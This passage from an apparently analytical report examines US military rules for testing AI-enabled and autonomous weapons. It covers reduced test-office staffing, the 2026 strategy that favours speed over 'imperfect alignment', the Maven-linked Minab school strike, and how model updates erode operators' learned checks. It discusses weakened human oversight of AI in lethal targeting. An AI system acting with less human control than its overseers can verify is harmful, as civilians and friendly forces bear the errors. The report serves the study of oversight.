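The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is more specific about operators. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including prototypes that a service issues for real operations, but not unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Software that labels tracks inside the gunner's vehicle is part of a weapon, but a separate program that suggests targets to a headquarters may not be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favors treating the whole software-driven "kill chain," from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

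The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander's decision to switch on an automatic mode in a particular place, for a particular threat, could be enough.

The requirements for the operator's screen and controls are easier to test. They must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions the person performs and which the system performs. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, by Hawley's account, the tactical director did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A display that met these requirements would have shown the mode,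 but testers could find out whether anyone noticed it only by testing with a busy crew.

The directive also requires realistic developmental and operational tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and limited in their effects, but the directive sets no numerical threshold. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Each service must certify that its operators have had the training to exercise judgment. This addresses one of Hawley's complaints about Patriot, though each service certifies its own training.

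Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgment. This is the closest the directive comes to demanding evidence about crews, but many weapons are exempt from the review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it.
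- Supervised autonomous weapons do not need it if they defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select only equipment, such as missiles or drones, as targets.

Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles would probably fit the second exemption. The supervised version of the gunner's weapon would probably fit too when it defends the vehicle, though it is less clear that a bridge counts as a staffed installation. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing and interface requirements. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for non-exempt weapons in cases of urgent military need.

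### What testers must evaluate

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, tells the services' operational testers what to examine in AI-enabled and autonomous systems. One item is how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its "expected performance envelope," the conditions in which it should work as designed. Another is whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react to prevent unintended results.

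Testers could test prediction by showing gunners a set of tracks and asking which ones the software will probably mislabel. They could test recognition and reaction by adding radar clutter that the software can't handle. Suppose 20 gunners face a wrong "hostile" label. Sixteen notice something odd and 15 of them override the label, but only nine do so within the eight seconds available. The testers could truthfully report that 75% of gunners recognized the problem and reacted, although only 45% prevented the shot. The manual sets no time limit, but its stated purpose is to prevent unintended results, which a late override doesn't do, so testers should report the 45%.

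Two other items are weaker than they look. Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system," which a high trust score might satisfy even if users trusted the software more than its performance justified. They must also measure "workload," but the manual defines this as how much work *the system* can handle. The manual calls elsewhere for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so a careful tester would measure the gunner's workload too.

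Each program's test plan has to include a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team. The manual sets no pass mark for the team, such as a maximum share of wrong labels that crews may accept.

As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) or "other advanced types of AI." The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these systems mature. General rules on operational testing still apply to them, as does Directive 3000.09 if they are part of a weapon, but their testers lack the manual's specific instructions. This gap already matters in practice. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the generative AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves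 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The two 2025 guidebooks, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, cover developmental testing, when engineers can still move a screen or change an alarm. They add much of the practical detail that the binding rules lack, including the advice on workload and representative crews described earlier. But the guidebooks are not binding, so a program manager who is short of time can skip any of it.

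### What is in force in December 2026

CSIS reports that President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was September 3, but as of early December there is no public sign of a revised directive. The January 2023 version therefore still appears to be in force, although the department could have changed it without announcing it.

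The memorandum also calls for standard test methods for high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted operators' judgment. In July a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the committee's approval does not make them law.

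Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to military AI in general, so it would cover a headquarters program that suggests targets as well as the software in the gunner's vehicle. A defence organization must appoint senior officers responsible for its use of AI. The ministry's principles also require that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers include ways to make this understanding possible.

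For weapons that select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement." That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American wording. The main difference is that the British rules cover more kinds of software, while the American directive requires a dedicated senior review for certain weapons.

### The operational test office after the cuts

The Army Test and Evaluation Command runs operational tests of Army equipment, but it is part of the Army, which is also the buyer. DOT&E provides an outside check for programs on its oversight list by approving their test plans and judging the results itself.

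On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's authorized civilian positions cut from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The number later rose to 45. The memo said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

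GAO published a count by unit in June 2026:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The land unit, which would most naturally handle the gunner's vehicle, had the most positions of the warfare units in May 2025 and the fewest in January 2026. It regained only one position after June 2025, while the cyber unit is nearly back to its old size.

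The May total in GAO's table is 37 below the 126 authorized positions, and GAO does not explain the gap there. Some of the missing positions may have been in two directorates that the reorganization abolished. One handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Losing it will probably make it harder for the office to write the missing test procedures for generative AI.

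The oversight list shrank as well. It held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts a fall from 251 to 152. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, so the drop overstates how many active programs lost their outside check. Others left because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

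Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff have more to do. The office had about one authorized civilian position for every two programs before the cuts and has about one for every four now. The comparison is rough because the positions include administrators and leave out military staff.

Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though GAO did not identify a fielded weapon where this had happened. Employees of a shrinking office have an interest in making this argument, but they are also best placed to know which test plans they no longer have time to read closely.

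The office also lost standing. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equivalent to two-star generals in dealings with the services. Ordinary program assessors took over these roles alongside their existing jobs, though the director told GAO that the office was working to make the positions supervisory. Rank matters because the office can only persuade, and an assessor who thinks a crew test is too easy may have to argue the point with a general.

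According to Senator Warren's office, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. Congress also directed the testing office to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of the year's spending law, but it had not done so by May 2026.

### Programs on the fast track

The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast route that includes the rapid prototyping described earlier. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the operational test office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. As of February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programs, according to a Military Times report on GAO's findings. The law does not explicitly place these programs under the office's oversight, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

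The consequences for the gunner's vehicle would depend on how the Army bought it:

| | Major program | Fast-track prototype not on the oversight list |
|---|---|---|
| Law requires an operational test before full-rate production | Yes | No |
| Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and understandable controls | Yes | Yes |
| Manual 5000.101 applies | Yes | Yes |
| Operational test office approves the test plan | Yes | No |

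The Army would still have to test the fast-track vehicle with realistic crews, because the directive applies regardless of how a service buys a weapon or whether the test office oversees it. But the Army would largely be checking its own compliance. The test office's staff told GAO they worried that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid operational and live-fire testing requirements. GAO did not say that any service had done this.

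GAO's December 2025 review of the department's test policies made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to GAO. Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of them.

### The withdrawn test reports

The operational test office (DOT&E) must report to Congress every year, and the law requires an unclassified version with no restrictions on sharing. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. On July 30, the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card for personnel and some contractors, to use the official collection.

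The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles," according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. That is a poor reason for hiding old reports that anyone could have copied for years, though the concern is reasonable in principle, since many harmless details together can reveal a weakness that none reveals alone. On August 17, POGO found the files still on the department's website, accessible to anyone who had the addresses, and it has posted its own copies.

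POGO also argues that the removal appears to break the law, because a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. Critics quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) see the change as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight while military spending grows. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the department to restore the reports and explain its decision by August 26.

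Restricting future reports would matter more than the missing links. A defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether later reports would appear only on the restricted network. The office's public reporting on Patriot is one reason outsiders know that crew training was still inadequate a decade after the 2003 shootdowns. Without such reports, researchers outside the government would find it much harder to tell whether crews of newer weapons have the same problem.

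## The case for testing before fielding and the case for fielding sooner

The Pentagon's leaders defended the cuts to the operational test office partly as a way to get weapons to troops faster. Supporters of crew testing want to protect the same troops. Their case depends on four claims:

1. A machine's accuracy does not reveal how crews will fail with it.
2. Tests with users find a useful share of those failures.
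3. Correcting the failures costs less before fielding than afterward.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of the delay.

The evidence for the claim about accuracy is strong. The claim about harm and delay rests on quantities that planners mostly have to guess.

### What a machine's accuracy leaves out

Better software can make a crew's results worse if the crew checks its work less. With the original software, which mislabels 50 tracks per 1,000, a gunner who checks every label lets 5 mistakes through. Suppose an update cuts the software's mistakes to 20 per 1,000, and the gunner trusts it so much that he or she checks only one label in five. The gunner catches about 4 of the 20 mistakes, so about 16 get through, about three times as many as before.

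The Patriot shootdowns are evidence that testing soldiers with automation before fielding matters in practice, because no test had checked whether operators would compensate for the software's known errors. Laboratory work also supports such testing. People who had to approve the decisions of a 90% reliable robot changed too many correct ones.

The claim gets weaker as the software's error rate approaches zero. If the software mislabels only 5 tracks in 1,000, a gunner who checks nothing does as well as the careful gunner did with the original version. But an enemy will look for conditions in which the software fails, so a program can't count on such a low error rate in war.

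### How much user tests find

To measure the share of failures that user tests find, someone would have to list the failures that appeared in service and check which ones testers had already recorded. Hawley did roughly this for Patriot and found that many of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in test results. But this evidence covers only one system, and Hawley already knew which problems to look for.

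Tests find common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If a screen confuses one crew in four, a test with 12 crews has a 97% chance of showing the problem at least once. If it confuses one crew in a hundred, the chance is only 11%. Testers can improve these odds by deliberately including conditions they suspect will cause trouble, but they can't include conditions nobody has thought of.

As the Patriot case showed, a finding also has to lead to a change. A crew test is worth little unless someone can delay the program until it fixes the problems the test found.

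### When corrections cost less

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats it as well understood that design changes cost more the later they are made. This is easy to believe of hardware, since a designer can move a screen in a drawing in an afternoon, but moving it in 200 finished vehicles means taking each one out of service.

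The claim is weaker for AI-enabled systems than for tanks, because a developer can send a software correction to 200 vehicles for little more than it costs to send it to four. But it applies more strongly to the people who use these systems, since a software update does not change a gunner's habits. Patriot's training problems, for example, outlasted several revisions of its software.

### Weighing harm against delay

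Suppose that the gunner's vehicle would save two lives a month in a war, but has a 40% chance of having a serious interaction fault. A crew test would find the fault half the time. If the Army fielded the vehicle with the fault, 15 people would die before anyone corrected it. The test would therefore save three lives on average (0.4 × 0.5 × 15), as long as the Army could fix the fault without further delay.

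| Plan | Lives lost to delay | Lives saved by the test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month test before fielding | 4 | 3 | Field now |
| Two-week test that finds as much | 1 | 3 | Test |
| Two-month test while the factory builds the vehicles | 0 | 3 | Test |
| Two-month test, but the fault would kill 30 | 4 | 6 | Test |

Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the answer, and a real program would not know most of these numbers. The calculation also combines different people's lives into one total. A delay endangers the soldiers at the bridge, while a fault may kill a helicopter crew or civilians who had no say in when the vehicle arrived.

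The delay is the easiest of these quantities to check. GAO reported in June 2025 that 79 major weapon programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. A two-month crew test is little more than 1% of that. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it usually exposes optimistic assumptions that managers made years earlier, though programs often blame their delays on late discoveries in testing. Skipping the test would leave the faults it could have found in the weapon.

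For software, testing can lengthen the wait by a large proportion. If a new AI model could reach users in 30 days, a two-month test would triple that time.

### Why field sooner?

Soldiers need a system that is better than what they have now, even if it is far from perfect. Suppose gunners without software misidentify 100 of every 1,000 aircraft. If they use the original software and check one label in five, they let 41 mistakes through. A tester might call that a failure, because a careful gunner would let only 5 through. But if the Army withholds the software until crews reach that standard, they will keep making 100 mistakes per 1,000 aircraft until then.

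The enemy also changes while testing is under way. By the time testers finish measuring how crews respond to one kind of drone, the enemy may be flying another kind along different routes, and the results would describe a threat that crews no longer face.

Real use can also reveal faults that trials are likely to miss. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a 120-trial test. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that over 100,000 people use the Pentagon's main AI targeting and intelligence program. If each of them used it once, they would encounter such a fault about ten times. They would also feel real fear, fatigue and boredom, which testers struggle to reproduce.

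Once users have found a fault, developers can repair it quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticize the Pentagon's recent approach but agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago. They also think that generative AI models change too often to be tested once and deployed forever.

These are good arguments, but two of them depend on conditions that a program has to create. Users can teach developers about a fault only if someone notices it. A gunner who accepts a wrong label usually doesn't know it was wrong, and so can't report it. Without logs, observers or planted errors, a program may not discover the problem until a helicopter crew has been killed.

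The comparison with current practice also assumes that the tool helps, which is often disputed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the increase, because other things about the campaign may have changed too. A program should therefore compare crews with and without the tool before claiming that a delay leads to more deaths.

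Fielding too early can also slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will bypass it. That is one possible explanation for what the Fort Carson crews did.

### The January strategy and NSPM-11

The argument for speed became policy in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In it, Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend.

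The strategy directs the Pentagon's chief AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech reported by Air University.

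The board can't waive the law on operational tests, but the Pentagon's instructions for testing human-machine teams and its rules on autonomous weapons are not statutes. The strategy does not list which of these requirements the board may waive, and it does not require the board to replace those it waives with another safeguard.

Thirty days is enough for some useful crew tests. A standing group of crews could run a prepared set of scenarios with planted errors in a week. But if testers want to know whether people are still checking the model's answers in the third week, they will have only about nine days left to analyze the results and fix any problems.

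The 30-day target applies to uses with very different risks. One of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" gives AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel. Another develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Someone using a new model can correct a mistake in a travel request the next day, but may never be able to correct a mistake in choosing targets.

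Hegseth also wants feedback from operators "within days not years," which testers have long wanted. The results will depend on what the department measures. Under the strategy, it will base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use a system and how the system affects their missions. High usage, like a high trust score, may reflect soldiers accepting every recommendation, including wrong ones. A measure of mission impact could capture the resulting harm, but only if officials choose to count it.

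The department expected its pace-setting projects to hold their first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Removing barriers evidently left some causes of delay in place.

President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), still emphasizes speed but gives testing a larger role. One of its four "pillars," adoption, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." Another, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to carry out testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

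The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for a training curriculum on what AI systems can and can't do. Officials had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for review. These steps could help crews, but the memorandum defines reliability and robustness as properties of the system. A program could meet both definitions without finding out whether operators notice the system's mistakes.

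Small Wars Journal read the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The text supports a milder reading, since it orders both speed and assurance without specifying which comes first when they conflict. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. It does assign officials to write the test methods and a risk strategy, so their complaint is fairer about money and enforcement than about planning. They also write that the memorandum mandates deploying new models within a month, but its public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

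### Staged fielding and tests scaled to risk

Staged fielding is a compromise in which a few units receive a limited version of the system, and the Army adds units and functions as evidence accumulates. On the first four vehicles, the system might label tracks without recommending that the gunner fire. If their crews caught at least 80% of planted errors, the Army could turn on recommendations, and later automatic fire against drones. If crews fell below that threshold, the Army would switch off the newest function.

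GAO found that leading companies start with a "minimum viable product," which has just enough capability to be worth releasing, and improve it in cycles with constant feedback from users. The comparison with military fielding is imperfect because a company can usually postpone a launch without putting its customers in danger.

Staging reduces harm less than it might seem to. Suppose a hidden fault gives each vehicle a 1% chance per month of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and the Army needs five months after the first accident to correct it. The results would be roughly as follows:

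| | 40 vehicles | 4 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first accident | 2.5 months | 25 months |
| Further accidents during the repair | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total accidents | 3 | 1.2 |

The smaller fleet avoids most of the later accidents, but it still has the first one, and the fault stays hidden for about two years. During that time the Army might decide the vehicle is safe and field the other 36. Staging works much better if observers plant errors and review the logs, because they can then find the fault without waiting for an accident. The Army was slow to use this opportunity with the SGT STOUT, whose crews had the vehicles for about two years before test teams joined their exercises.

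Testing can also be scaled to the harm a failure could do. An assistant that summarizes maintenance manuals might need only a few days with a dozen mechanics. A program that recommends targets should get a longer test with realistic staff, planted errors and time pressure. But a system's risk can change even when its software stays the same. If a headquarters starts using the summarizing assistant to sort intelligence reports about possible targets, the assistant needs the longer test.

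### Proposals from CNAS and the Senate

CNAS suggests ways to make testing both faster and better. It recommends that operators work alongside developers early in a program, and that testers and operators keep revising performance measures together. It also wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI." With shared, validated simulation tools, each program would not have to build its own.

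CNAS also recommends rewriting test-safety rules for uncrewed systems. The current rules exist partly to protect pilots and crews, but an uncrewed system can sometimes crash without hurting anyone. Looser rules for such tests could save time without removing any evidence about operators. CNAS wants developers to make explaining the machine's behavior to operators an early priority. The transparency experiments suggest that this will help only if the explanations give operators information they need and don't already have.

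The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would put more of the requirements into law. A senior Pentagon official would have to review an autonomous weapon or AI capability before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. In the second review, the official would verify that interfaces and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment, and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause the system to fail.

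The Barrier Removal Board could not waive these requirements because they would be statutory. The bill would also close the gap for fast-track programs by making the operational test office responsible for testing the systems the bill covers, however a service buys them. That would be a great deal of work for an office that lost most of its civilian positions in 2025. The Pentagon's separate office for responsible AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten positions filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

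The bill sorts weapons into two levels according to the danger they would pose if they failed. Both levels go through the same reviews, so testing is matched to danger mostly through a requirement that it be consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended attack. During a conflict, officials could temporarily waive the updated legal review, but the bill has no similar waiver for crew tests. This protects the tests when commanders are under the most pressure to skip them, but it makes no exception for cases where soldiers would be safer with a partly tested tool than with none.

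The bill's exemptions may matter more than the reviews. It would exempt supervised autonomous weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or drones, a class that includes Patriot's automatic mode and probably the supervised version of the gunner's vehicle. Under the Pentagon's existing directive, such weapons skip the senior review but must still meet the testing requirements. The bill's testing section would not cover them, because it applies only to systems subject to the bill's general policy, from which they are exempt.

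### Maven and the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Many critics of AI targeting cite the strike as an example of people trusting a machine too much. The public evidence so far supports some of that account but does not settle its central claim.

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is a decision aid that combines intelligence from many sources and does not fire weapons itself. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials said they relied on it in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data that put the total at 13,000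 strikes in 38 days.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives these figures, and some other counts are higher. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, though the head of US Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times reported that the school had been there for several years and had its own website.

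The allegations about AI come mainly from unnamed officials. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), the Pentagon's investigators blamed the strike partly on old intelligence and satellite images, and partly on staff relying on AI to help choose targets.

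Maven reportedly included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the use of AI in the strike had not violated the company's "red lines," according to News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026). heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently was not decisive in choosing the target.

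David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, but even if so, that person may not have checked the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September likewise warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

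The pace of the campaign can't settle the question either. If an analyst takes 30 minutes to check a target, 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war. But a faster campaign does multiply the mistakes caused by errors in the underlying data. If one target record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and nobody catches it, 13,000 strikes will hit about 13 wrong places.

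The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so several explanations remain possible, and more than one may be true:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Could a user test have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Military records were out of date | The site's database entry and the date of its last review | Perhaps, but an audit of the records would be more direct |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Logs showing that they approved targets without opening recent images | Yes, with outdated records planted among good ones |
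| Staff had too little time | Better checking by the same staff on slower days | Yes, if the test ran at a wartime pace |
| Specialists did not review the site | Staffing records and review procedures | Only if the test used the staff actually available |

If the records alone caused the mistake, planners working from a paper list could have made it too. To show that Maven made the mistake more likely, investigators would need to compare how carefully staff checked targets with and without its recommendations.

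The changes made since the strike support both sides of the argument about speed. By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of them, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Developers added these functions within seven months, during a war, but only after the school had been hit. The system still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases by itself, so an analyst who dismisses one of the new warnings would be relying on the old record.

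## Whether test results still hold when the AI changes

An analyst who had learned in February 2026 which of Maven's recommendations to doubt was using a program with new warnings and functions by September. A test in February would have been evidence about how people with a certain amount of practice used one version of the software, with the data and tools it had at the time. If the users or the system change, the result may no longer apply.

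An AI system can change when a developer releases a new model or an administrator connects the existing one to another database. Some systems remember earlier work, so they behave differently after a month of use even if nobody has installed anything. Unchanged software can also perform worse because of drift, a gradual change in the conditions it works in. For example, the enemy may start flying drones that were not in the training data.

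Operators also change, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes reliance as something people keep revising as they use a system. It cites research in which people who got little feedback on performance fell back on rules of thumb, leading some to rely too much and others too little. The gunner at the bridge gets very little feedback, since nobody reports back on whether an aircraft that flew away was really a drone. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people learn after every problem whether they and the AI were right, then rate their trust from 0 to 10. This kind of experiment can show how trust responds to known mistakes, but not how it develops over weeks in which most mistakes go unnoticed.

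Pentagon policy will make these changes more frequent. The January 2026 strategy from the Department of War says the department must be able to "support and sustain rapid model updates across all echelons." If a company releases a new model every 90 days, units adopt it at once, and a crew test takes 60 days, the results would describe the current model for only the last 30 days of each cycle. Users may also have several models to choose from, as *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August. Someone who has learned where Gemini tends to go wrong can't assume that Grok and ChatGPT fail in the same places.

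### An update that helps the software and hurts the team

Suppose the gunner's software labels 1,000 tracks and gets 50 wrong. Forty of the mistakes involve aircraft in the valley, where the radar picture is cluttered. Ten involve aircraft over open country, and none involve aircraft over the river. After a few months, the gunner has learned to check every label in the valley and accept the rest. As before, a check catches nine mistakes in ten.

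An update then fixes all the mistakes in the valley but introduces 20 over the river:

| Location of aircraft | Wrong labels before update | Missed before update | Wrong labels after update | Missed if gunner still checks the valley | Missed if gunner checks the river instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| River | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Open country | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
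| **Total** | **50** | **14** | **30** | **30** | **12** |

After the update, the software's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, but the number of mistakes that get through also rises, from 14 to 30, because the gunner is working as carefully as before but in the wrong place. If the gunner were told that the mistakes now happen at the river, the number that get through could fall to 12, which is fewer than before the update.

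Retesting the software alone would show only the improvement. A retest with newly trained crews could also miss the problem, because they would never have learned to check the AI's results for the valley and trust its results for the river. Testers need crews who have used the old version long enough to form habits.

### Experiments on updates

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game that created this situation. Players decided whether boxes were defective with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. If they accepted Marvin's answer, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead choose a "compute" option, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's answer would also earn nothing on average, so players had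 to learn when Marvin was wrong. Its mistakes followed a simple rule, such as getting every blue square wrong.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the new mistakes were a subset of the old ones. For example, Marvin might now fail only on *small* blue squares. For others, Marvin began making mistakes on boxes it had previously judged correctly. Players did better after the first kind of update. After the second kind, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

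The payments show why the second kind was so costly. A player who knew exactly when the original Marvin failed would earn $3.20 per 100 boxes. If the update moved all of Marvin's mistakes to boxes where the player had learned to trust it, and the player kept the same habits, 65 of the 80 accepted answers would be right and 15 wrong, and earnings would fall to 20 cents.

The game is good evidence that changing where an AI makes mistakes can do more harm than reducing their number does good, but it does not show how large the effect would be for soldiers. It could be larger, because players saw the result of every decision and could relearn quickly, while the gunner might go on trusting the river labels for months. The effect could also be smaller if the software's errors follow no pattern that people can see, because the gunner may then have had few useful habits for an update to spoil.

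Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions on three tasks. In predicting hospital deaths, one retrained model ranked patients by risk better than the old one but made errors on 60% of the cases the old model had gotten right. Most updates are probably less disruptive, since few involve 25 times as much training data.

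A high score is not necessarily reassuring. In the gunner's case, if the ten mistakes over open country stay the same, the new software gets 930 of the old version's 950 correct labels right. It scores 98%, but the 20 labels it newly gets wrong are over the river, where the gunner no longer checks. For accurate systems, testers should therefore count new mistakes in the places where operators have stopped checking.

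Developers can also train a model to avoid new mistakes. During training, a program adjusts itself to reduce a penalty, called the loss, for wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model more likely to keep the old one's correct answers. Up to a point, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that the loss grew. A military customer usually can't retrain a commercial model this way, but it can run both versions on the same labeled examples and see which ones only the new version gets wrong.

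Operators may not notice a bad update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that telling users about an update can help restore trust after a failure. But telling the gunner that the software is now 97% accurate would probably lead to less checking, while a warning that it now makes mistakes over the river would show the gunner where to check. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) identified a notable gap in research on how people respond to updates in real use, particularly unexplained ones, and there is even less evidence about soldiers.

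### Agent Network and the assumptions behind testing

AI agents complicate testing because they can change a great deal from one update to the next. An agent is software that receives a goal and works toward it over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools.

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, the battle-management project in its January strategy. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company.

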